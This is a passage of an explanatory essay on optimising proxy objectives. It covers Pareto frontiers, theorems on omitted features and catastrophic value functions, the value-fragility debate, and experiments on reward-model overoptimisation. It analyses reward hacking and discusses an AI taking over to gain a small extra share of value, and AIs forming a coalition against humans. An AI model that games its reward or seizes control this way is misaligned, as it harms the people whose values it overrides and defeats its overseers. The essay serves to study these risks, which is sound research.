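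The floor avoids this problem because the official sets it on Ben's scale alone, though somebody still has to decide how high it should be. Changing the units doesn't affect which budget maximises the product, but moving the zero points can. If we count Ada's score from 90, her lowest score on the frontier, and still count Ben's from 0, maximising the product puts the whole budget into parks. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining uses the product and sets each party's zero at the score they would get if the talks failed. To apply this to a town budget, the official would have to say what happens if Ada and Ben can't agree.

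Weighted sums can also miss points on the Pareto frontier where it bends inwards. Consider a workshop that makes chairs and tables. It works ten hours a day and makes one item an hour, but switching from one product to the other takes two hours. In a day it can make 10 chairs, 10 tables or a mixture of 8 items, such as 4 of each. From 4 of each, it can't make more of one product without making fewer of the other, so (4, 4) is on the Pareto frontier, but it lies inside the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

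A weighted sum of the numbers of chairs and tables will always favour 10 items of one kind over a mixture of 8. If a chair's weight, w, is at least as large as a table's, 10 chairs score 10w and a mixture of 8 items scores at most 8w. If tables have the larger weight, 10 tables win for the same reason. Requiring at least 3 tables gives 5 chairs and 3 tables, while maximising either the smaller of the two counts or their product gives 4 of each.

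*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) describes the inability to reach points where the frontier bends inwards as a fundamental limitation of weighted sums, and also uses a search method that can reach them. In its experiment on reducing bias, the two methods found similar frontiers, and the search method's main advantage was that it covered a substantial part of the frontier with fewer settings. The limitation matters in practice only if the frontier bends inwards.

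Even then, passing over the mixture may be the right choice. If the workshop makes only chairs one day and only tables the next, it averages 5 of each per day, which is better than 4 of each. For a single decision, tossing a coin between the extremes gives the same average, and two parties who care only about expected utility should both prefer the coin to the mixture. Maximising the weighted sum loses something valuable when the agent can neither alternate nor randomise, for example because a customer needs four chairs and four tables tonight. An agent that weights its possible objectives by credence is also maximising a weighted sum, which is why the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the frontier's shape to study agents unsure of their own goals.

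### When the proxy omits a feature

All these rules protect only what the official can measure. Ada's function at least includes both goods. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has a theorem about proxies like hers, which include every feature but trade them off wrongly. Many other proxies omit a feature completely.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who gives an AI system a proxy for the designer's utility. The state of the world is a list of features, each with a lower bound. Increasing any feature raises both the designer's utility and the cost of the state, which must stay within a limit. The proxy increases with some of the features but doesn't depend on the rest. The model assumes only two things about the system's behaviour, that it moves the world through feasible states and that its proxy score approaches the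 highest possible level in the long run.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose some omitted feature is still above its bound in the final state. Lowering it slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged but frees resources, which the system can use to increase a feature that the proxy counts. This raises the proxy score, so the original state can't have maximised it.

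Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with an algorithm that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of the four can't exceed 100, so the best state has 5 of each and a total of 20. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

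Suppose the system starts with 2 of each measured feature and 6 of each omitted one, for a total of 16. It can first raise each measured feature to 3.7 without lowering the others, which brings the total to 19.5. To raise them further, it has to lower the omitted features, diversity and well-being. If it lowers both equally, the world soon reaches the ideal state, with 5 of everything. But the proxy score there is only 10, and the highest possible score is 14.1, so the system continues until diversity and well-being are both at 0. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot what happens for every pair of features the designers might have chosen to measure, and true utility eventually falls below its starting level in every case.

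The damage in this example has a limit because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below 0. The paper's main theorem describes when there is no such limit. It concerns the states that stay within the cost limit and reach at least some chosen level of utility, ignoring the lower bounds for the moment. However low that level is, the set of these states must be compact, meaning it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any change to the world that goes far enough either exceeds the cost limit or pushes utility below the chosen level.

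If the set is compact at every level, optimising any incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. Conversely, if the set isn't compact at some level, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns or rising costs can make the set compact, so the condition isn't unusual.

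An example from Neth illustrates where such large losses come from. True value is the sum of two features, happiness x and beauty y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the last. The best state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, maximising the proxy gives 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises to 4.32 and the total drops to −5.68. The extra ten-unit loss of beauty adds only 0.07 units of happiness, but it still raises the proxy score because the proxy leaves beauty out.

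Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways to avoid this conflict. If the system could hold every omitted feature at its present level, the designer could write a proxy that rises only when utility rises. Alternatively, the designer could keep changing the proxy. They define a feature's sensitivity as the extra utility, per unit of resources, from devoting a little more to it. In the recommendation example, the features in shortest supply are the most sensitive. At the start these are revenue and engagement quality, so the designers' proxy is good until all four features reach 5. The designers should then change it or stop.

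This method also assumes that the system doesn't destroy resources for no gain. A proxy made of the most sensitive features then guarantees an improvement over a small enough step. Without that assumption, only switching the system off immediately guarantees no loss. The strongest result combines the two ideas. The world converges on the best state if the system trades the least sensitive feature against the most sensitive while holding all others fixed, and the designer keeps updating which two those are.

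Neth objects that this requires measurements the designer lacked, which is why they used a proxy. To know which features are most sensitive, the designer must be able to measure all of them and their effects on true utility. Neth more modestly suggests "chill optimization", which means optimising the best proxy available and stopping when things get worse. The designer then needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that is difficult to tell if the harm takes years to appear or something unrelated is also making things worse.

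### Lower bounds and balance

Neth accepts that the omitted features end up at their lower bounds, but doubts that compactness explains when this does harm. The theorem describes what would happen if a lower bound were low enough, and the actual bound may not be. In the example of happiness and beauty, compactness holds wherever the world starts, but whether optimisation does harm depends on the starting point. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, maximising happiness raises the total to 4.25, because the lower bound on beauty limits the loss. If it starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, the same optimisation lowers the total.

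Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some number, then every state within the resource limit has at least that much utility. The set of these states is not compact, because features can be lowered without limit and so the set stretches to infinity. Neth gives an example by replacing the total x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), an S-shaped function that maps every total to a value between 0 and 1 and preserves their order. The best state and the state that maximises the proxy stay the same, but compactness now fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could reply that their theorem is about unlimited losses, which can't occur if utility has a lower bound. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves open when optimising a proxy does ordinary, limited harm.

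Neth proposes two conditions to answer this. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximises true utility. Optimising the proxy sends all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so it can't reach a state that maximises true utility when Minimal Balance holds. As informal support, Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where some parties have no representative. A good settlement would presumably not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing.

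This is plausible for many things people value, but it is not true of all objectives. In the town, Ben's favourite plan has no parks. If the official counts only libraries, Minimal Balance fails, and maximising the count produces Ben's favourite plan. When value is linear and the frontier is straight, the best point is usually in a corner, where some feature is at its minimum. A best state with some of everything typically requires diminishing returns, which many real goods have, or a frontier that bulges outwards.

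Missing the best state may still leave people better off than they were. Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound today and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy must then make things worse than they are today. This condition does separate the two starting points. With no beauty, the total can't exceed 4.25, which is below the total of 6 at (3, 3) but above the total of 4 at (2, 2), so Actual Balance holds at the first point and fails at the second. Likewise, if the official counts only parks, the condition holds for Ben at (50, 50) and fails at (30, 30).

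These conditions also depend less on the exact utility values. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against the present one. The S-shaped function changes neither, so applying it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it requires that losing the omitted feature be worse than the status quo. But it is useful because people can often judge directly whether it holds. Neth's example is a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department can ask whether it would be worse off than today if its papers had no significance, however many it published. If so, it has a reason not to maximise the number of papers without limit.

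The result about omitted features holds even if true utility doesn't increase with the features in the proxy. Suppose people care only about x and use y as a proxy because the two were correlated in the past. If x and y compete for the same resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum. Neth suggests this as an explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation. Unlike the explanations based on selection, it involves no random error.

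The most doubtful premise in both papers is that the agent can always turn a saving on one feature into a gain on another. Agents affect features through actions, and one action often changes several features together. A school that can raise its test scores only by hiring more teachers will probably improve the untested subjects as well. The conflict begins when the school can also cancel art lessons to make room for test practice. A proxy may therefore work well for an agent with few options and badly for one with many, even if the proxy and the true objective stay the same. The theorems describe only where optimisation ends, so they don't show how soon the harm arrives.

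## Which kinds of near agreement limit the loss

If two utility functions differ by at most e on every feasible outcome, an agent that fully optimises one of them loses at most 2e by the standard of the other, however many options the agent has.

### An error limit that holds everywhere

To prove this rule, let u be the true objective and v the proxy. Let b be the best feasible outcome according to u, and c the outcome that the agent picks because it is best according to v. Then:

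1. u(c) is at least v(c) − e, because the functions differ by at most e at c.
2. v(c) is at least v(b), because the agent picked c.
3. v(b) is at least u(b) − e, because the functions differ by at most e at b.

Together, these steps imply that u(c) is at least u(b) − 2e.

The proof uses the errors at only two outcomes, c and b. The exact regret is the amount by which the proxy is too high at c, plus the amount by which it is too low at b, minus the proxy's margin between the two. By Ben's standard, Ada's function scores the parks-only outcome 10 too high and the libraries-only outcome 10 too low. It puts the parks-only outcome ahead by 10, so the regret is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. The loss gets close to 2e only when the proxy scores the two outcomes almost equally.

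An error that is the same for every outcome therefore causes no loss. If a proxy is always 50 too high, the agent still makes the right choice. The rule also covers gambles, because functions that differ by at most e on each outcome differ by at most e in expected utility. An agent that stops within d of the proxy's maximum loses at most 2e + d.

But the limit has to hold for everything the agent can bring about, and a more capable agent can bring about more. The straight line the farmer fitted to fertiliser doses between 0 and 1 keeps rising above 1, so the farmer will use all the fertiliser available.

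| Most doses available | Largest error of the line | Limit on the loss (2e) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 38 | 5 |
| 30 | 44 | 87 | 20 |

The farmer's records are the same in every row, so the farmer can't use them to tell which row applies. The table also shows that a large error can be harmless. At 10 doses the line badly mispredicts the size of the harvest, but it still scores the best dose highest.

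To use the 2e rule for a powerful agent, testers would have to check the error on outcomes that nobody has seen. In practice, they check a sample. At best this shows that the error is small on almost all outcomes, which is a much weaker guarantee.

### One error among many outcomes

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross and three colleagues, examines whether an agent's value function can pass a test of similarity to the human one and still lead to disaster. In the paper's basic scenario, researchers train the agent until its value function passes such a test, then let it optimise the world.

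To answer this for agents of any kind, Cross and colleagues define an optimiser very generally. It is a rule that takes a value function, a starting probability for each outcome and a level of power, and returns new probabilities. With no power, the probabilities stay as they were. More power never lowers the expected score. As power grows without limit, the probability of a score near the maximum approaches 1, and the expected score approaches the maximum. (For functions with an upper and a lower bound, the only kind that the theorems cover, each of these last two requirements implies the other.)

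Many procedures fit this definition. One goes straight to a single top-scoring outcome. Another, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(k × score), where k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. It moves probability gradually towards high scores.

A value function is η-catastrophic if optimising it with unlimited power lowers the expected true value to η or below, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser the agent uses. Here η can be any level from the worst feasible value up to, but not including, the best. If the true value falls to the worst feasible level, the function is called catastrophic. Optimising an η-catastrophic function causes a regret of at least the best feasible value minus η. The paper calls this difference the maximum regret, but it must be the minimum, because the remaining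 value is at most η.

The simplest case has a finite number of outcomes. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People score the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent's function matches these scores except that it assigns 1 to the crash. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser with the agent's function produces the following results.

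| Power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The test in this case limits the share of outcomes on which the two functions may differ. Scores run from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. If people don't regard any feasible outcome as perfect, a catastrophic function can pass as soon as the test allows a single error, because that error may give the worst outcome a score of 1. The 2e rule doesn't help, because the error at that outcome is 1, so the rule limits the loss to 2, and no loss can exceed 1 anyway.

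A second theorem is more encouraging. If people do regard some outcomes as perfect, and their function takes at least three different values, the test can safely tolerate as many errors as there are perfect outcomes. Suppose people gave a score of 1 to both trains going straight. The agent's function would then score that outcome and the crash equally. Some optimisers would choose the good outcome, so the function would no longer be catastrophic. This result is reassuring largely because the definition of catastrophic is strict. An agent that broke the tie by tossing a coin would still crash the trains half the time.

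The number of outcomes also grows quickly. Twenty on-off switches have more than a million settings. If only one setting is faulty, researchers testing at random without repeats must try 95 per cent of the settings to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

### A narrow spike at the worst outcome

Continuity doesn't rule out such an isolated fault. In the second model of Cross and colleagues, an outcome is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The human function and the agent's function are both continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Testers draw outcomes at random from a distribution that gives each single outcome probability zero. The agent passes if the chance of an error larger than α is below β.

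Some catastrophic function passes the tests however small the testers make α and β, and whatever people value. We can build one by flattening the human function slightly, so that no outcome scores quite 0 or quite 1. This changes each score by less than α. We then add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at one of the worst outcomes, and a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else to restore the required range. Random tests will rarely hit the spike or the dip if both are narrow enough. But the tip of the spike is the only outcome with a score of 1, so every optimiser ends up there.

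A small example shows when the harm arrives. Let an outcome be a single number between 0 and 1, and let its true value be that same number. Flatten the function so that it runs from 0.05 to 0.95, then add a spike at 0 and a dip at 0.5, each reaching 0.001 to either side. The proxy and the true value now differ by more than 0.1 on only about one outcome in 400. With all outcomes equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimiser that uses this proxy gives:

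| Power (k) | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.31 |
| 300 | Less than 0.01 |

Somebody who watched this agent up to a power of 50 would have good reason to trust it. Making the spike narrower delays the collapse by an amount that depends on the search method. A Boltzmann optimiser is as likely to land on the spike as off it at a power of about 184, or about 234 if the spike is a tenth as wide. An agent that draws candidates at random and keeps the best would need about ten times as many draws to find the narrower spike.

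If testers knew the single worst outcome, they could check it directly and rule out a complete catastrophe. But a spike right beside that outcome could still bring the true value arbitrarily close to 0.

A limit on how steeply the functions can rise would be more useful, because it would exclude narrow spikes. Suppose that moving every coordinate by up to some distance can't change either function by more than that distance. This is the strictest limit that still lets a function go from 0 to 1. If the functions differ a lot at one outcome, they then also differ noticeably at all nearby outcomes, where a random test may detect the error.

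If β is 0.001, all outcomes are equally likely and there is only one coordinate, no error can exceed α + 0.002, so the 2e rule gives a strong guarantee. With three coordinates, the limit is α + 0.2. With ten, this calculation allows an error of 1, the entire range of scores, because a neighbourhood that extends far in each of ten directions can still be a tiny fraction of the whole space. A smooth function may therefore need far more testing in a complicated world than in a simple one.

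### Existence and likelihood

These theorems show that catastrophic functions can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how probable training makes each possible function. Machine-learning systems seem to favour simple functions, and a function with a spike exactly at the worst outcome doesn't look simple. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function, which in the formal theory means a choice of universal computer. Cross and colleagues point out that this choice can make the probability of any particular function as high or as low as one likes. An estimate would therefore have to be based on which functions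 a particular training method tends to produce.

This seriously limits how much the result matters in practice. A developer who deploys a system that has passed a strict test might run a very small risk, and the paper gives no reason to put it at 50 per cent rather than one in a billion. The paper does establish that the test result alone can't justify a guarantee.

However, an error can cause harm without being as peculiar as the spike in the proof, which sits at the worst outcome because the theorem is about total catastrophe. An agent goes wrong whenever an error ranks any poor outcome above the good ones, and there may be a great many poor outcomes. Image classifiers are known to have narrow errors of roughly this type. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a completely different answer. They find these pictures by searching for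 them, and an optimiser also searches for whatever scores highest. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit the search, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions.

### The right values at the wrong rates

An agent may also value everything that people value but make the wrong tradeoffs between those things. In the third model of Cross and colleagues, human value increases with each attribute on a finite list. The agent's function increases with all the same attributes, so it omits none of them, but it may trade them off differently. The paper calls such a function a tradeoff proxy.

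If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, the worst possible result of fully optimising a tradeoff proxy is the point on the Pareto frontier that people like least. The agent won't stop inside the frontier, because there it could still raise its score by improving one attribute without worsening another. But every point on the frontier gets the highest feasible score under some tradeoff proxy, because we can always draw a contour of equal scores that touches the feasible set only at that point, with all higher-scoring points beyond it, outside the feasible set.

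For example, a restaurant agent buys ingredients and cooks meals. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely. This outcome maximises some function that increases with satisfaction.

The same theorem also provides a guarantee. Ben scores the worst plan on the town's frontier at 90, so an official who optimises any function that increases with both parks and libraries will choose a plan at most 10 points below Ben's best. If his true value were √x + √y, he could lose up to 29 per cent. To judge whether it is dangerous to value the right things but trade them off at the wrong rates, we need to look at the worst point on the frontier.

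How bad that point can be depends on the feasible set. The frontier can include the worst feasible outcome only if the set contains a combination that is better than each of the others in some attribute and worse in another. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with such a point but don't consider it a natural shape. The town has no such plan, because the official can always do worse than (100, 0) by leaving money unspent. If the town instead had separate budgets of 50 for parks and 50 for libraries, (50, 50) would be the only plan on the frontier, and every tradeoff proxy would choose it.

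This theorem covers much more than near agreement. A function that counts one park as equal to a million libraries is also a tradeoff proxy. The agent may need rates that extreme to reach the far end of a curved frontier. When the rates are only slightly wrong, the loss on a quarter-circle frontier is very small. The theorem shows that listing every attribute is not enough, because the rates between them matter too.

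### When one reward can safely replace another

A stricter standard is that replacing one objective with another should never do any harm. According to Cross and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking and found that essentially no pairs of reward functions are "unhackable". They worked with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards along the way. Roughly, a pair is unhackable if no change in the agent's behaviour can raise the expected total of one reward while lowering that of the other.

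This is so hard to satisfy because two functions can rank outcomes in the same order but rank gambles over them differently. Suppose one function scores three outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. A gamble with a 55 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 45 per cent chance of the worst has an expected score of 0.55 on both functions. That is better than getting the middle outcome for certain on the first function, but worse on the second.

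The same thing happens with almost any two functions if the agent can choose all the probabilities freely. Expected utility changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one outcome to another. If two functions differ in more than their zero point and unit, and neither is constant, some small shift of probability raises the expected score on one and lowers it on the other.

Perfectly safe substitutes are rare, but that doesn't imply that most substitutes are dangerous. In the example, the error runs from 0 to 0.1, so an agent that optimises the first function can lose at most 0.1 as measured by the second. An unhackable pair guarantees no loss, whereas the 2e rule only keeps the loss small, but many more pairs satisfy the rule with a useful value of e.

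### Is human value fragile?

These results bear on an older dispute about AI. Cross and colleagues trace it to a 2009 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that human value is fragile. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that a future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth".

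Yudkowsky supports this with examples in which an AI has nearly all human values but lacks one. An AI that didn't dislike boredom might replay a single ideal experience for ever. Without any concern for contact with reality, it might put people into machines that give them pleasant illusions. An AI that placed no value on consciousness might fill the future with apparent flourishing that nobody experiences. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose absence would have such an effect, not that this is true of every value.

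In each example, the AI's objective omits a feature completely. Carlsmith notes an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that these are quite specific ways of being "slightly different". The examples don't show that a small error in the weights, or a random small error, would be equally bad. Yudkowsky has sometimes suggested that a random small error would be. He imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and expects value to fall off rapidly as random changes accumulate in it.

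*In Praise of Boredom*, another essay from the same debate, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would be worst. It adds that if an alien species evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". This suggests a narrower claim, that much else could differ without making the future worthless.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates several claims that people often confuse. He defines value fragility as the claim that a future optimised very intensely for one set of values will be poor by the standard of a slightly different set. A second claim is that agents whose motives differ slightly at the start will still have different values after they have reflected fully. Carlsmith doubts this, and expects many small variations on a single person to end up with the same values. A third claim is that capable agents will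 optimise as intensely as the argument assumes.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If all the agents in question would converge on reflection, small differences between them now would matter little, even if value is extremely fragile. If nobody ever optimises that intensely, the fragility of value may never lead to a loss. Predicting a bad future from an AI whose final values are slightly off requires the first and third claims. Extending that prediction to every AI whose motives start out slightly off also requires the second.

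Carlsmith also separates the quality of the future after an AI takeover from the AI's reasons for attempting one. If taking over were very easy, even an AI that found a human-run future 99 per cent as good as its own ideal might take over to gain the last 1 per cent. That argument barely depends on fragility. Fragility matters more when a takeover is difficult, because an AI that expects humans to optimise the future for slightly different values may see little worth in that future, and so have more reason to take the risk.

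Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found. Once an extreme optimiser leaves the range where two utility functions are correlated, the outcome it picks will be about as good, by the true standard, as a random outcome from the larger space, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little.

Carlsmith says that this is not airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. The 2e rule shows why that account matters. Two functions that are close on every feasible outcome aren't fragile with respect to each other. But "slightly different" can also mean close in description, and two functions whose descriptions differ by one symbol, such as a minus sign, may disagree about everything.

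### If the argument also applies to people

The extremal argument applies to any two slightly different sets of values, including those of two people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of an ideal experience, or life inside a machine that supplied one. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, each regarding the others' ideal future as a waste. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should not trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that slightly changed their mind.

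One response is that humans would converge if they reflected long enough, because they share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing. But Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown these similarities are enough, and that convergence is a strong and convenient hypothesis to adopt without defending it.

Another response is that the argument proves too much. Carlsmith himself expects that a great many humans, even with complete power, would make a future far better than one full of paperclips (the standard example of a worthless goal). If that is right, small differences in values don't always ruin the future, and we can ask which ones do. This is only weak evidence against fragility in general, since nobody has observed a person optimising the whole world. It also doesn't settle the case of an AI whose values differ from human values more than humans' values differ from one another.

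Carlsmith adds that people with different values have lived together partly because none of them could remake the world alone. He suggests the problem is as much about the balance of power as about values, but he doesn't think dividing power among many AIs would solve it. If one AI wants staples, another thumb-tacks and a third paperclips, their compromise may contain nothing that people want.

A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay questions a stronger version of the worry, that adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse for everyone else. If that were true, population growth would be bad for each person already alive, because it reduces that person's share of power. The reader doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The comparison works because people trade and can build on one another's ideas. The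 reader accepts that it would fail for AIs that were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

### Values that leave room for others

Some objectives are easy to satisfy at the same time, even under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith gives the pair "make at least one paperclip" and "maximise paperclips". An agent that pursued the second would also satisfy the first, though the reverse isn't true. People whose main aim is to prevent suffering could also be fairly content with a world of paperclips, or of rocks, since neither contains suffering.

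A little concern for others can also limit the loss if those others have modest needs. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.99 to the share of all resources that it uses for its own purposes and a weight of 0.01 to human value, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Let human value be 1 − exp(−1000s) when people receive a share s of the resources, so that a tiny share gives them most of what they could want. The AI then does best by its own standard if it gives people about 0.23 per cent of the resources, which provides about 90 per cent of the possible human value.

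If human value instead rose in direct proportion to resources, the same AI would give people nothing, because each unit would be worth 99 times as much to it when used for its own purposes. A small amount of concern for people therefore protects them only if human values or the AI's own values have strongly diminishing returns. Carlsmith thinks such concern could fairly easily make value fragility false when values need few resources. But it has to be concern for what people actually want, and an AI could get that slightly wrong too.

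Grace gives a different reply, based on how AI systems learn. Faces could also be called fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a human face. But systems that learn faces from photographs don't usually leave out the nose. They learn the whole pattern at once, and their remaining errors tend to be small and spread over many details. If AI systems learn human values in a similar way, they may be unlikely to leave out consciousness or boredom.

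Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the real test is whether the most face-like image a network can find looks human. A face generator imitates typical faces and doesn't search for the highest possible score. When researchers adjust an image only to activate part of a classifier as strongly as possible, they often get a noisy pattern that looks like nothing in particular, unless they also constrain the image to look natural. A system can therefore model ordinary faces very well and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face.

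## What experiments on trained AI systems show

The harm from optimising a proxy depends on what errors the proxy has and how soon an optimiser encounters them. Theory alone can't settle either question, but experiments on trained AI systems give partial answers. Many of these experiments study language models, which developers often train in two steps. They first collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements by scoring each answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and the second step optimises it.

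### How the true score rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true objective. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies.

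They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n selection among the language model's answers. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the training process changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure optimisation pressure, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gold score R, counted from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

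Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. If the peak comes at 100 candidates, the formula implies that about three-quarters of the peak gain is left at 10,000 candidates and none at about 5 million.

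Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

The curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less regular. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, a remark about tornadoes, had a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

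Proxy reward models did better when they were larger or had more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation against the same proxy than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce either the rise or the decline in gold score, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure under both methods.

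The decline rules out the mildest explanation, that the proxy's errors are normal and independent of the gold score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then reward extremely long ones. They concede that errors with a different distribution could also cause the decline, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

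The most important caveat is that the "true" reward was itself a model, so its mistakes count as truth, as when it scored the pothole answer to the riddle above the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another in ways that they don't resemble people, so the results may not transfer to human judgement. Their design also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. For instance, a labeller may approve an answer that only looks right.

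In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer and larger models and examined how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The gold model and the proxies came from different model families, which may make shared mistakes less of a concern, but the scores treated as true still came from a model.

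The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To explain this, Aouad and colleagues propose a theory in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. In this theory, if every answer is relevant to every prompt, M comparisons can raise the average reward by at most √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. This limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40 per cent.

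The data support slow growth more firmly than they support this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small to matter. The square-root form did better for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. The theory explains only how high the peak can be, not why the true reward then falls. The proof that the limit is nearly attainable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. The decline must therefore come from the ways trained reward models fall short of the best possible estimate.

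Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with the true score replaced by how often GPT-4, another language model, judged the answers better than human-written ones. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in this rate.

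### Whether the decline is inevitable

In a small enough artificial world, researchers can write down the true reward exactly, so they don't need a gold model. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, most with no more than a few hundred states. In each world they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy under increasing pressure.

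The true reward ranged from 0 for the worst behaviour in each world to 1 for the best. Harm was measured as the drop from the highest true reward at any optimisation pressure to the true reward at full pressure. Some drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points.

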